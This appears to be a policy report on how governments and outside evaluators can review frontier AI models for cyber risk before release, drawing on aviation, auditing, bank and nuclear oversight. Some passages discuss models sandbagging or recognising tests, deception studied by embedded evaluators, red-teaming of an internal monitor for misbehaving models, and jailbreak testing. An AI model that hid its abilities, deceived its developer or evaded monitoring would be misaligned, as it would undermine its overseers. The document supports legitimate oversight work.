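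Congress tightened the system in December 2020, partly by requiring the FAA to approve individual members of the delegated units. The FAA also took back the final safety sign-off on each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of that work, with Boeing and the FAA signing off aircraft in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors therefore still do the job they are supposed to oversee, and can compare their results with Boeing's.

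For AI, the nearest equivalent is the internal team that each signatory of the White House Accord promised to form. It would start from a weaker position than Boeing's delegates, who owed a legal duty to the FAA, applied detailed public standards and could draw on decades of accident records. An AI company's team has only the company's policy to apply. Aircraft designs also change slowly after certification, and a sensor fails by accident, whereas an attacker would deliberately search for a situation that the tests left out.

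Copying an AI model and repeating a test costs far less than repeating a flight programme, so a state that delegates the review could still rerun a random sample of the tests. It would also need to know about every late change. If Model M's developer gave the model new hacking tools after reviewers had read the safety assessment, without telling them, it would repeat Boeing's mistake of 2016.

### Private auditors and who pays them

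Outside auditors avoid the delegate's worst problem, which is being employed by the company. But if the company hires them, it can also drop them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress then created a board that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can bar them from the work. A levy on those companies funds the board.

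Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also call for disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely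 that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited went on to cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the source of the money. It also relied on rechecking, which is easy when a second engineer can measure the same chimney. Rechecking an assessment of Model M is harder, because two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether the model is dangerous. Random assignment works best with many auditors, but only a handful of groups can assess a frontier model.

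AI developers still choose their evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic funds this work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. The Enron case supports this rule, because Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services.

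Some non-profits refuse fees. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It therefore still depends on the companies, since one that dislikes a report can refuse access next time. Refusing fees also leaves open who will pay for a much larger programme, a question that a Brown University computer scientist raised in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

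A levy could deal with both problems if the state also assigned the auditors and the law guaranteed them access. If six large developers each paid $5 million a year, the levy would raise $30 million a year, three times CAISI's budget. The payment would be 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the leading companies.

### Examiners inside banks and reactors

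Government examiners work inside the largest US banks, and fees from the banks pay for much of the supervision. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, described their powers in a CNBC interview reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管* (2026). Supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or force out its managers, and in extreme cases they can close it. The evaluators AI companies have invited in can only investigate and report. Hill said that if the company picks the evaluators, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department.

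Bank supervision also offers a useful standard for judging a review. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on the mathematical models that banks use to price loans and measure risk. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. Under the guidance, this depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. For Model M, an effective challenger would have no bonus that depended on the release, would know how real attackers break into networks, and could make the developer rerun a test or delay the launch.

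Banks are supposed to organise this challenge themselves, while examiners check that it works. The challenge failed at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. One of the bank's trading offices had exceeded a risk limit, and a new model roughly halved the office's reported risk. The bank's own investigation later found that the model ran on a chain of spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. It also found some evidence that the model's reviewers had rushed under pressure from the trading office. The bank lost about $6 billion on the office's trades, even though government examiners worked inside the bank throughout.

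Examiners can also find problems and still act too late. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as its peers. A later review found that Federal Reserve examiners had acted slowly, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top regulatory official, blamed committees that let everyone avoid responsibility. She also wants examiners to focus more on material financial risks and less on procedure. Other regulators are making similar changes. In October, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop their new limits on examiners because of risks that AI makes worse, as Hill reported in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* (2026).

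Long familiarity can also make an examiner too sympathetic to the company they examine. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticised the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation for not requiring the case managers on its bank supervision teams to rotate, as Sanneh reported in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (2026). Rotation would be harder in AI, because an examiner might need most of a year to learn one developer's systems and few people could replace them.

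The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power reactors since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. The plant's owner must give them office space and immediate access to the plant, and its employees may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The inspectors check safety equipment, watch the control room and read the plant's own fault reports. The NRC employs them and recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry. Inspectors traditionally leave a site after at most seven years.

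Even so, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to disaster under the NRC's oversight. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. NRC staff had suspected cracking in the area and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost had heavily influenced that decision. The NRC had inspectors on site and the power to shut the plant, but it was reluctant to use that power.

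A resident inspector at an AI company would have a different job from one at a nuclear reactor. A reactor's licence sets measurable limits, and its inspector can go and look at a leaking pipe. At an AI developer, the signs of trouble are more likely to be in millions of lines of logs. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. A resident examiner would need computing power and good search tools.

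### What came of the September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited bank supervision when he pledged to bring outside evaluators into his company and give them nearly the same access as its own risk staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. By December, Anthropic had come much closer to keeping its promise.

The case for working inside a company is that a test of the finished model comes too late for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, says in its post *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

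The companies and evaluators then argued about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

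Anthropic announced an agreement with METR on 15 October that gives six METR employees company computers, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that the company can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Only METR has these terms. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

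METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or certain details of how the models are built. In a cyber review, the lack of customer data matters most, because real users' conversations contain some of the best evidence about whether criminals get past a model's safeguards. METR would have to rely on Anthropic's account of those conversations. METR has nonetheless shown that it will disagree with the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that in October METR questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

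OpenAI's programme had a worse start. In October the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a pilot by Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a few models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment. OpenAI approves each member of the team, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models,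 but the unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

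The four OpenAI assessments concentrate on whether models deceive their developer during training and internal use, and whether the developer's monitoring would detect it. Deception matters for cyber because a deceptive model could hide its skills or break into systems by itself. But none of the four assessments reviews a cyber safety determination, and a team that studied deception for four months might never ask whether a criminal could use the released model to attack a hospital. A state that wants to rely on embedded evaluators should first check that somebody has asked them to assess the risk it cares about.

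### When the reviewer wants the capability

The NSA's director decides which models the June order covers, and the government can help choose who gets early access. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its job, and a model that finds unknown flaws could help it do so. This creates a possible conflict of interest that a food inspector, for example, doesn't have.

A government has good reasons to consider using an intelligence agency. Its staff already hold security clearances and know how hostile states attack, including methods that victims have never made public. A civilian tester might judge Model M's technique harmless because it looks crude, while an NSA analyst might recognise it as one that has just worked against a power company. Intelligence agencies also have long experience of guarding secrets from foreign spies, who may want to steal an unreleased model.

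A column in Semafor in August 2026 argued that the real use of the federal framework is to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence. On this view, secrecy is sensible, and nobody should expect the process to certify that a model is safe. That may well be right, but if so, a developer should not be able to present its participation as evidence that the government has checked its safety determination.

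Two past cases give reasons to worry about an agency with both roles. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years. It eventually told Microsoft, reportedly because someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In May, criminals used the stolen tool to spread the WannaCry program to unpatched computers, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. An earlier case involved NIST itself, which in 2006 adopted a standard for generating random numbers that included a method the NSA had promoted. Researchers showed the next year that whoever chose the method's constants could have built in a secret way to predict its output. After press reports in 2013 that the NSA had done so, NIST told people to stop using the method.

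With Model M, the conflict could push the NSA in several directions. It might delay the release so that it could use the model before its adversaries did, or ask others to wait before telling defenders about the flaws the model had found. It might also approve the release too readily to keep a useful supplier happy. Early access is valuable to security firms too, so the agency could favour its own contractors when it helps choose partners. Because these motives conflict, an outsider who suspects bias can't correct for it by treating every NSA finding as too strict or too lenient.

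Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter can overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The secrecy involved also keeps other experts from finding mistakes in the NSA's tests.

### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to separate the agency that judges a model from the agency that wants to use it. After Edward Snowden's leaks, President Obama's review panel recommended in 2013 that the NSA's defensive directorate become a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive work in 2016, arguing that each side benefits from what the other knows. Britain separates the roles further for AI. UK AISI, part of a civilian department, tests the models, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on what the results mean.

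In the United States, CAISSI could be responsible for the test and write the conclusion, while the NSA supplied attack methods and classified test networks. CAISSI would need more cleared staff, more money and a director the White House could not remove after a few days in the job. Otherwise, the NSA would still do most of the work and the White House could still influence the result.

Separation would not settle what happens to the flaws a model finds during testing. The US government already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws its agencies discover. Several agencies take part, and the NSA runs the secretariat. The published charter allows agreements with private partners to limit disclosure, and these could include a developer's confidentiality agreement. A better rule for model reviews would require every new flaw to be reported to the software's maintainer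 within a fixed period, perhaps seven days, unless a senior official outside the NSA signed a written exception.

Any such rule will have to cope with a large number of flaws. The government reported disclosing 39 in the 2023 fiscal year, fewer than half of the 81 that GPT-6 Cyber helped researchers find in Firefox. A board that debates each flaw separately could delay repairs for months even if every member wanted disclosure.

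Inspectors general, who investigate government agencies from within, could check whether officials follow the rules. They can read classified records, and their work on the 737 MAX and Davis-Besse shows that they can uncover embarrassing facts, though both investigations came after the failure. An inspector general could examine a sample of model reviews every three months to check how long the agency took to report flaws, whether it asked for a delay and how it chose the early partners. The inspector would also need protection from dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, and a judge who later found the dismissals unlawful did not reinstate them.

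Published summaries would let outsiders check some of this. Britain tried a version of this with the Chinese company Huawei, which from 2010 paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared British staff examined the equipment it sold to British phone networks. A parliamentary committee criticised the arrangement in 2013 as a form of self-policing, and the government added an oversight board, which the head of the National Cyber Security Centre later chaired. The board published annual reports, and in 2018 and 2019 it said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had inspected was the code running on the networks.

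Those reports were blunt and useful, and they did not teach anyone how to attack a phone network. But the British government had no plans to use Huawei's equipment as a weapon, so its officials had less to hide. A summary can also leave out the most important number. The American government published the number of flaws it had disclosed, 39, but not the number it had kept secret, so readers could not tell whether it usually disclosed them.

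A useful summary for Model M would give the version the agency tested, the date, the agency's conclusion and its confidence in it, and whether any part of the government had asked for a delay. It would also report how many new flaws the model found and how many of them the agency had passed on for repair. The government should publish a summary for every model it reviews, on a fixed schedule. If it published only good results, people would learn to treat a missing summary as a warning, and officials would come under pressure to soften their findings so that they could publish one.

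### Which reviewer could help with Model M

An outside auditor could confirm from the records that Model M's 10 cyber-range attempts took place and that all of them failed. CAISI could repeat them with better tools and more time. The NSA could judge whether the simulated network resembles those that hostile states attack. An examiner who already worked inside the company might know whether the developer had made 15 attempts and left out the five that succeeded.

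Only some of this is possible in 30 days. A laboratory with enough staff could start testing as soon as it got the model, and an auditor could start as soon as the parties agreed on access. But Anthropic and METR took about a month to turn a public pledge into a working arrangement, although they already knew each other well. An examiner who arrived after Model M's developer had announced its release date would spend much of the remaining time learning where the records were.

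## The documents and access a review needs

Model M's reviewers have 30 days and could spend most of that time reading the wrong files. They can find the relevant files faster if the developer first writes out its full argument for release, with the evidence for each claim. Engineers call this document a *safety case*.

### How a safety case works

In a safety case, a developer uses evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 and that other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted it.

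*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could write a safety case for cyber risk. The top claim, that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is too broad to test, so the developer splits it into claims about particular attacks, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Nobody can safely test that on a real power station, so the developer substitutes a claim about a test, for instance that the model does no better than an apprentice security worker on a set of hacking puzzles. The substitution works only if the puzzles resemble the real task, and the developer must state and defend this assumption in writing. The developer also lists "defeaters", or reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

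This version of the argument no longer works for leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly all of the hard competition puzzles in its tests, so OpenAI could hardly claim that it was no better than an apprentice. The developer of such a model has to argue that the model still fails at something harder, such as a complete attack on a hardened target, or that safeguards stop attackers from using its skills. The template covers only what a model cannot do, so a developer that relies on safeguards needs to add the argument for them itself.

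A well-structured safety case can still be unsound. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal for using the method on AI, included a sample case and warned that the sample might not be sound even for near-term systems. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write the case after they have built the model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because test planes didn't crash. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms an earlier decision. Feakins and colleagues also discuss a related worry from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of building a case for a conclusion.

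A reviewer can ask for the earliest dated draft of the safety assessment to check that it is more than an after-the-fact justification for the release. The draft can show whether the developer wrote down before testing which results would stop the release.

### A safety case for Model M

Model M's developer has not written a safety case, but its claims fit into a short one:

- Top claim: releasing Model M to the public through the developer's own servers carries no unacceptable cyber risk.
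- Capability: Model M cannot break into a well-defended network. The evidence is the cyber-range test, with no success in 10 attempts.
- Safeguards: attackers cannot get serious help from the public version. The evidence is 1,000 hours of expert attacks that produced no universal jailbreak.
- Response: if an attacker gets help anyway, the developer will notice and stop it. The developer has offered no evidence.
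- Identity: the public will get the same model and safeguards that the developer tested. The developer has offered no evidence.
- Assumption most likely to fail: a model that cannot break in alone cannot help a person much either.

This assumption is weak because the range test measured Model M working by itself. A criminal group could steer the model, correct its mistakes and take over where it got stuck. The developer therefore needs a separate claim about how much the model helps human attackers, supported by an experiment, such as one that compares how far people get with and without the model. If the experiment showed that the model helps substantially, the case for release would depend on the safeguards and on the further assumption that the hired experts were as skilled and persistent as real attackers.

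The table below adds the missing claim and one about the choice of attacks, and lists what a reviewer would need for each claim. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Access needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered the attacks that matter | Written scenarios with an attacker, a method and a target; comments from outside experts | Internal risk assessments; staff interviews; intelligence on how hostile states attack |
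| Model M cannot break into a well-defended network alone | Range attempts at full effort with refusals off; the test plan; logs of every run | Version without safeguards; reasoning traces; permission to fine-tune; internal records |
| Model M gives a human attacker little extra help | An experiment comparing people with and without the model | Version without safeguards; the experiment's raw data |
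| Safeguards block serious misuse | Expert attacks on the release version; how often each filter misses a harmful request | Ordinary queries; filters the reviewer can switch on and off; filter scores |
| The developer would notice and stop misuse that got through | Alerts, response times and account suspensions from earlier models | Monitoring records; staff interviews; some customer conversations |
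| The public gets the model that passed the tests | Digital fingerprints of the files; release settings; a list of changes since testing | Release records; a way to fingerprint the weights; ordinary queries after release |

A reviewer who starts from the developer's claims will also ask for less access. Most of the claims in the table can be checked without the model's weights, and customer conversations, which METR cannot see at Anthropic, matter mainly for one claim.

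### What to request in writing

The reviewers of Model M should ask for seven things on the first day:

- Test plans, dated before testing began. Suppose the plan counted any stolen password file as a success, but the final report counted only control of the whole network. The developer could then truthfully report ten failures even if Model M had stolen passwords in four of them.
- All runs, including failed and discarded ones, with the reason for each discard. A crashed simulator is a good reason to throw out a run. A run that the model won by an unexpected route is not.
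- Full transcripts, meaning each command the model issued and each reply it received. They show how close a failed attempt came.
- Tool and budget settings. The reviewer needs to know which hacking tools the model had, how long it could work and how much computing it could use.
- The exact version of the model in each test, since a developer may have tested an earlier one than it plans to release.
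- Internal disagreement, such as a memo from an engineer who thought the range was too hard or the release too early.
- Changes made after testing, to the model, its filters, its tools or the list of customers who get a less restricted version.

The request should also include every dated version of the developer's safety policy. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Without a log of changes, an outsider can't tell a reasonable revision from a threshold the company moved because a model was about to cross it. They also found no sign of internal audit in seven of the twelve policies they scored, so at many companies a reviewer can't assume that anyone has checked these records.

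Developers sometimes offer a statement instead of a document. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosure into minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels. At the minimal level, a developer might only answer yes or no to questions about its tests. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Such an assurance is useful if a false one would carry a penalty, but the reviewer still can't see how the company reached it. At the comprehensive level, a reviewer gets the full internal reports and transcripts.

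Ten long attempts on a cyber range could produce thousands of pages. The reviewer should receive them in a searchable form and choose which to read closely, since a developer choosing the sample could select the least revealing runs. If a company withholds records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, with arbitration available if the two sides disagree.

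### What a public system card leaves out

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows why a government can't base its review on public documents. The card reports that Sol never produced a complete working attack on browsers and other well-protected programs. To check this, a reviewer would need the logs of Sol's searches and the partial exploits, and would have to judge how far each exploit was from working. Attackers could use the same material, so OpenAI could not safely publish it before the programs' makers had fixed the flaws.

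OpenAI reported that its repairs stopped the best jailbreak from its automated search. A reviewer would need the jailbreak itself, not just the published result, to reword it and test whether the repairs still held. For Terra and Luna, which OpenAI did not separately assess for the Critical level, a reviewer could ask for any attempts its staff had made, or confirm that there were none.

Redactions are a poor guide to how much evidence is missing from a report. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, so METR could comment on what the company had removed from the public version. METR could do this because the removed evidence was in the original report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers another Anthropic report, from February 2026. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment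 on specific redactions in that report, but the report still relied heavily on evidence outsiders couldn't see. It only summarised the results of private test suites, internal monitoring and a survey of how staff used the models.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers models used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states near the top that, except where noted, METR knew of no further redacted information that was important to its conclusions. A government could include the same statement in a public summary of the Model M review and extend it to cover evidence that never appeared in the developer's documents.

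### From ordinary queries to the weights

A reviewer can use ordinary queries to find out what a customer could get from Model M. This is the right way to test the complete product, including its filters. But if the model declines to write an exploit, the reviewer can't tell whether it lacked the ability or refused. There are also far too many possible requests to try them all, and a normal customer account may limit use too tightly for a proper test.

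A reviewer needs a version of the model without safeguards to tell whether the model fails a task because it refuses or because it lacks the ability. Developers can usually supply a "helpful-only" model, which they have not trained to refuse, and can let the reviewer switch off the surrounding filters one at a time. The reviewer then learns what an attacker could do if every safeguard failed, and which safeguard blocks the most misuse. The reviewer also needs the public version, because tests of the helpful-only model do not directly measure how the public product behaves.

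Reasoning traces are the text a model produces while it works through a problem. They can show whether Model M failed at the range because it missed a way in or because it concluded that it was in a test and stopped trying. Apollo Research raised a similar concern in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might have partly reflected its ability to recognise tests. Reviewers should ask for the raw text, since a summary may omit the sentence that explains the result. Even raw traces can mislead, because they do not always include what drives the model's behaviour.

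A reviewer with permission to fine-tune can train the model further on chosen examples. This can bring out skills that no prompt would reveal, including ones the model is hiding. It also shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy. However, the training may teach the model something new. If it does, a success overstates what the released version can do. A failure may only mean that the reviewer chose poor examples. Charnock and colleagues group fine-tuning with other kinds of partial access to a model's internals, such as seeing the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. With those probabilities, a reviewer can get a precise estimate from fewer runs.

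A reviewer can learn things from internal records that no amount of access to Model M would reveal, such as that its developer had thrown away five successful attempts. But those records include only what somebody wrote down and the company handed over. A reviewer working inside a company's systems can also test its claims about monitoring. According to METR, one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's internal system for catching misbehaving models, and found several new weaknesses.

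Staff interviews can fill some of those gaps. An engineer may know that the team chose the range because it was available, or that a manager cut the attempts short. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it interviewed key employees and used internal documents and written answers. But an interview is of little use if the employee is frightened. CNBC quoted Mikita Balesni, one of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October, as saying former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account of the dismissals. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that METR has since proposed that developers allow private interviews. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News'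 *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A government could go further and protect anyone who answers a reviewer's questions.

With full access to the weights, a reviewer can watch and alter the model's internal activity as it runs. Researchers have used such methods on open models to find harmful behaviour that ordinary questioning missed, and to look for signs of deliberate underperformance. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside evaluators trying this on a closed model. The tools are also immature, so finding no problems is only weak evidence that the model is safe. A reviewer also can't learn anything from the weights about the filters around a model or the people who decided to release it.

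Deeper access in one area can't replace another kind of access. Charnock and colleagues read the EU's code of practice as already requiring companies that sign it to allow queries before release, to give access to reasoning traces and the model versions with the fewest safeguards, and, in most cases, to allow at least 20 business days. They acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways.

### How much the reader still has to trust

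Two reviewers can both report "we found no serious problem" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reviews apart.

At AAL-1, auditors test one system for a few weeks or months. They can switch its filters off, read its reasoning and speak to a few key staff, but they accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. A typical conclusion would be that auditors found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The reader has to trust that the company has hidden nothing relevant and that its documents match its practice.

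An AAL-2 audit takes months. Auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, inspect logs and decision records, interview people across the company, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They would probably notice if the company had reported only its favourable results. The reader still has to trust that the sampled areas were typical and that the company was not actively deceiving its auditors.

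An AAL-3 audit lasts several years, and someone other than the company pays for it. The auditors get access to the weights and the right to examine anything in the company. Readers no longer have to take the company's word for much, but they must trust that the monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

AAL-4 is designed to catch a company that is determined to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, and tamper-resistant hardware records what the company has run. The reader only has to trust that nobody has invented a completely new way to get around the system or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

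In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of 2026. They did not expect AAL-3 before 2027, and said AAL-4 was not yet feasible. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 review costs $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, the 36 reviews a year in the earlier NSA example would cost $10.8 million to $21.6 million, more than the budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. At AAL-2, the same reviews would cost at least $36 million. Only an AAL-1 review would fit into Model M's 30 days, unless the reviewers already worked inside the company.

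The higher levels mainly remove reasons to doubt the company's honesty and help less with a badly chosen test. An AAL-4 audit could prove beyond reasonable doubt that Model M failed ten times on a cyber range, even if that range was unlike any network a real attacker would face.

### Theft, trade secrets and delay

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who stole Model M's weights could run the model with no filters, monitoring or account checks, and the developer could never take the weights back. More limited access can also leak secrets. For example, researchers have worked out details of a model's internal structure from the word probabilities it returned.

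Reviewers rarely need their own copy of the weights, and the risk of theft is a strong argument against giving a government one. They can send their tests to the developer's servers, where the weights stay. For the most sensitive work, they can use a secure room on company premises, with company computers and no phones. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean rooms" to examine each other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions that other industries already use, including background checks, escorts, accounts that expire automatically and a log of every file a visitor opens.

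The government also has secrets to protect in a cyber review. The NSA would not want to run a classified attack technique on a developer's computers, where employees might see it. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents neither side can read, could in principle protect both the tests and the weights. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use. A government-funded research centre with cleared staff and secure facilities may be more practical for now. The Federation of American Scientists names several that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from AI developers. But the developer would have to let the centre run the model on site or connect to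 the developer's servers.

Trade secrets cause more friction than theft because they are often part of the evidence. A rival might gain a great deal from knowing how a developer trained Model M to use hacking tools, but a reviewer needs the same information to judge whether the tests were hard enough. Reuters reported two safeguards under discussion in the autumn: company employees could watch embedded evaluators at work, and an evaluator could be barred from working at two laboratories at once. The first would conflict with Brundage and colleagues' proposal for test environments that stop the company from observing the tests, so that it can't learn to pass them. The second should apply to individuals and not to whole organisations, because the few groups able to do this work are in demand at several companies.

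Legal limits on use would answer more of the objection. An agreement could let an agency use what it learns about Model M only for the review, ban it from passing training methods to contractors, and set a date for deleting the files. US federal employees already face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets without authorisation. Reviewers also have to secure their own systems. METR (2026) says it confirms new logins, escalates alerts left unresolved for 12 hours, and has its security tested at least once a year. An agency that can't match those measures should not expect to receive a developer's most sensitive files.

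Delay has drawbacks, especially if defenders are waiting for the model, but a hurried review may achieve very little. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They think evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because there is no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. Model M's 30 days include at most 22 business days, so the 20 business days in the EU's code would fit only if access began almost immediately. Standard contracts and a named contact at the company would save some time. Reviewers could also start on an unfinished version of the model if they repeated the most important tests on the final one.

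### Is the released model the one they tested?

A developer may change a model between the review and the release, by accident or on purpose, so reviewers may not know whether the released model is the one they checked. British inspectors faced the same uncertainty with Huawei's equipment.

The basic check on a model's weights is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. If anyone alters a single number in the weights, the hash changes. Model M's reviewers could compute a hash on the developer's servers when they test the model and again on release day, without taking a copy of the weights. If the hashes differed, the developer would have to explain the change, and the reviewers should repeat a short set of tests. A different hash wouldn't prove bad faith, since developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run.

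Matching hashes are not enough. Brundage and colleagues warn of *configuration drift*, in which the weights stay the same but the system around them changes. The developer might relax a filter, give the model a new tool, raise usage limits or send some requests to a different model. Reviewers should record these settings along with the hash. They also need a list of every version the developer supplies and who gets it, because a check on the public version would miss any less restricted version offered only to selected customers.

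After release, reviewers can compare the service's answers with those of the model they tested. Researchers developed most of these methods for customers who suspect that a provider is selling them a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites research by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the original weights.

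The approach in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) suits a government review well. The checker collects answers from an approved version of a model, keeps them as a fixed reference, and repeats the same procedure later. A lasting difference from the reference is evidence that the model has changed, but it doesn't prove which weights are running. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the genuine model answers consistently and a cheaper one may get wrong. In simulations, this method detected 95% of cases in which a provider sent as few as 15% of requests to a substitute.

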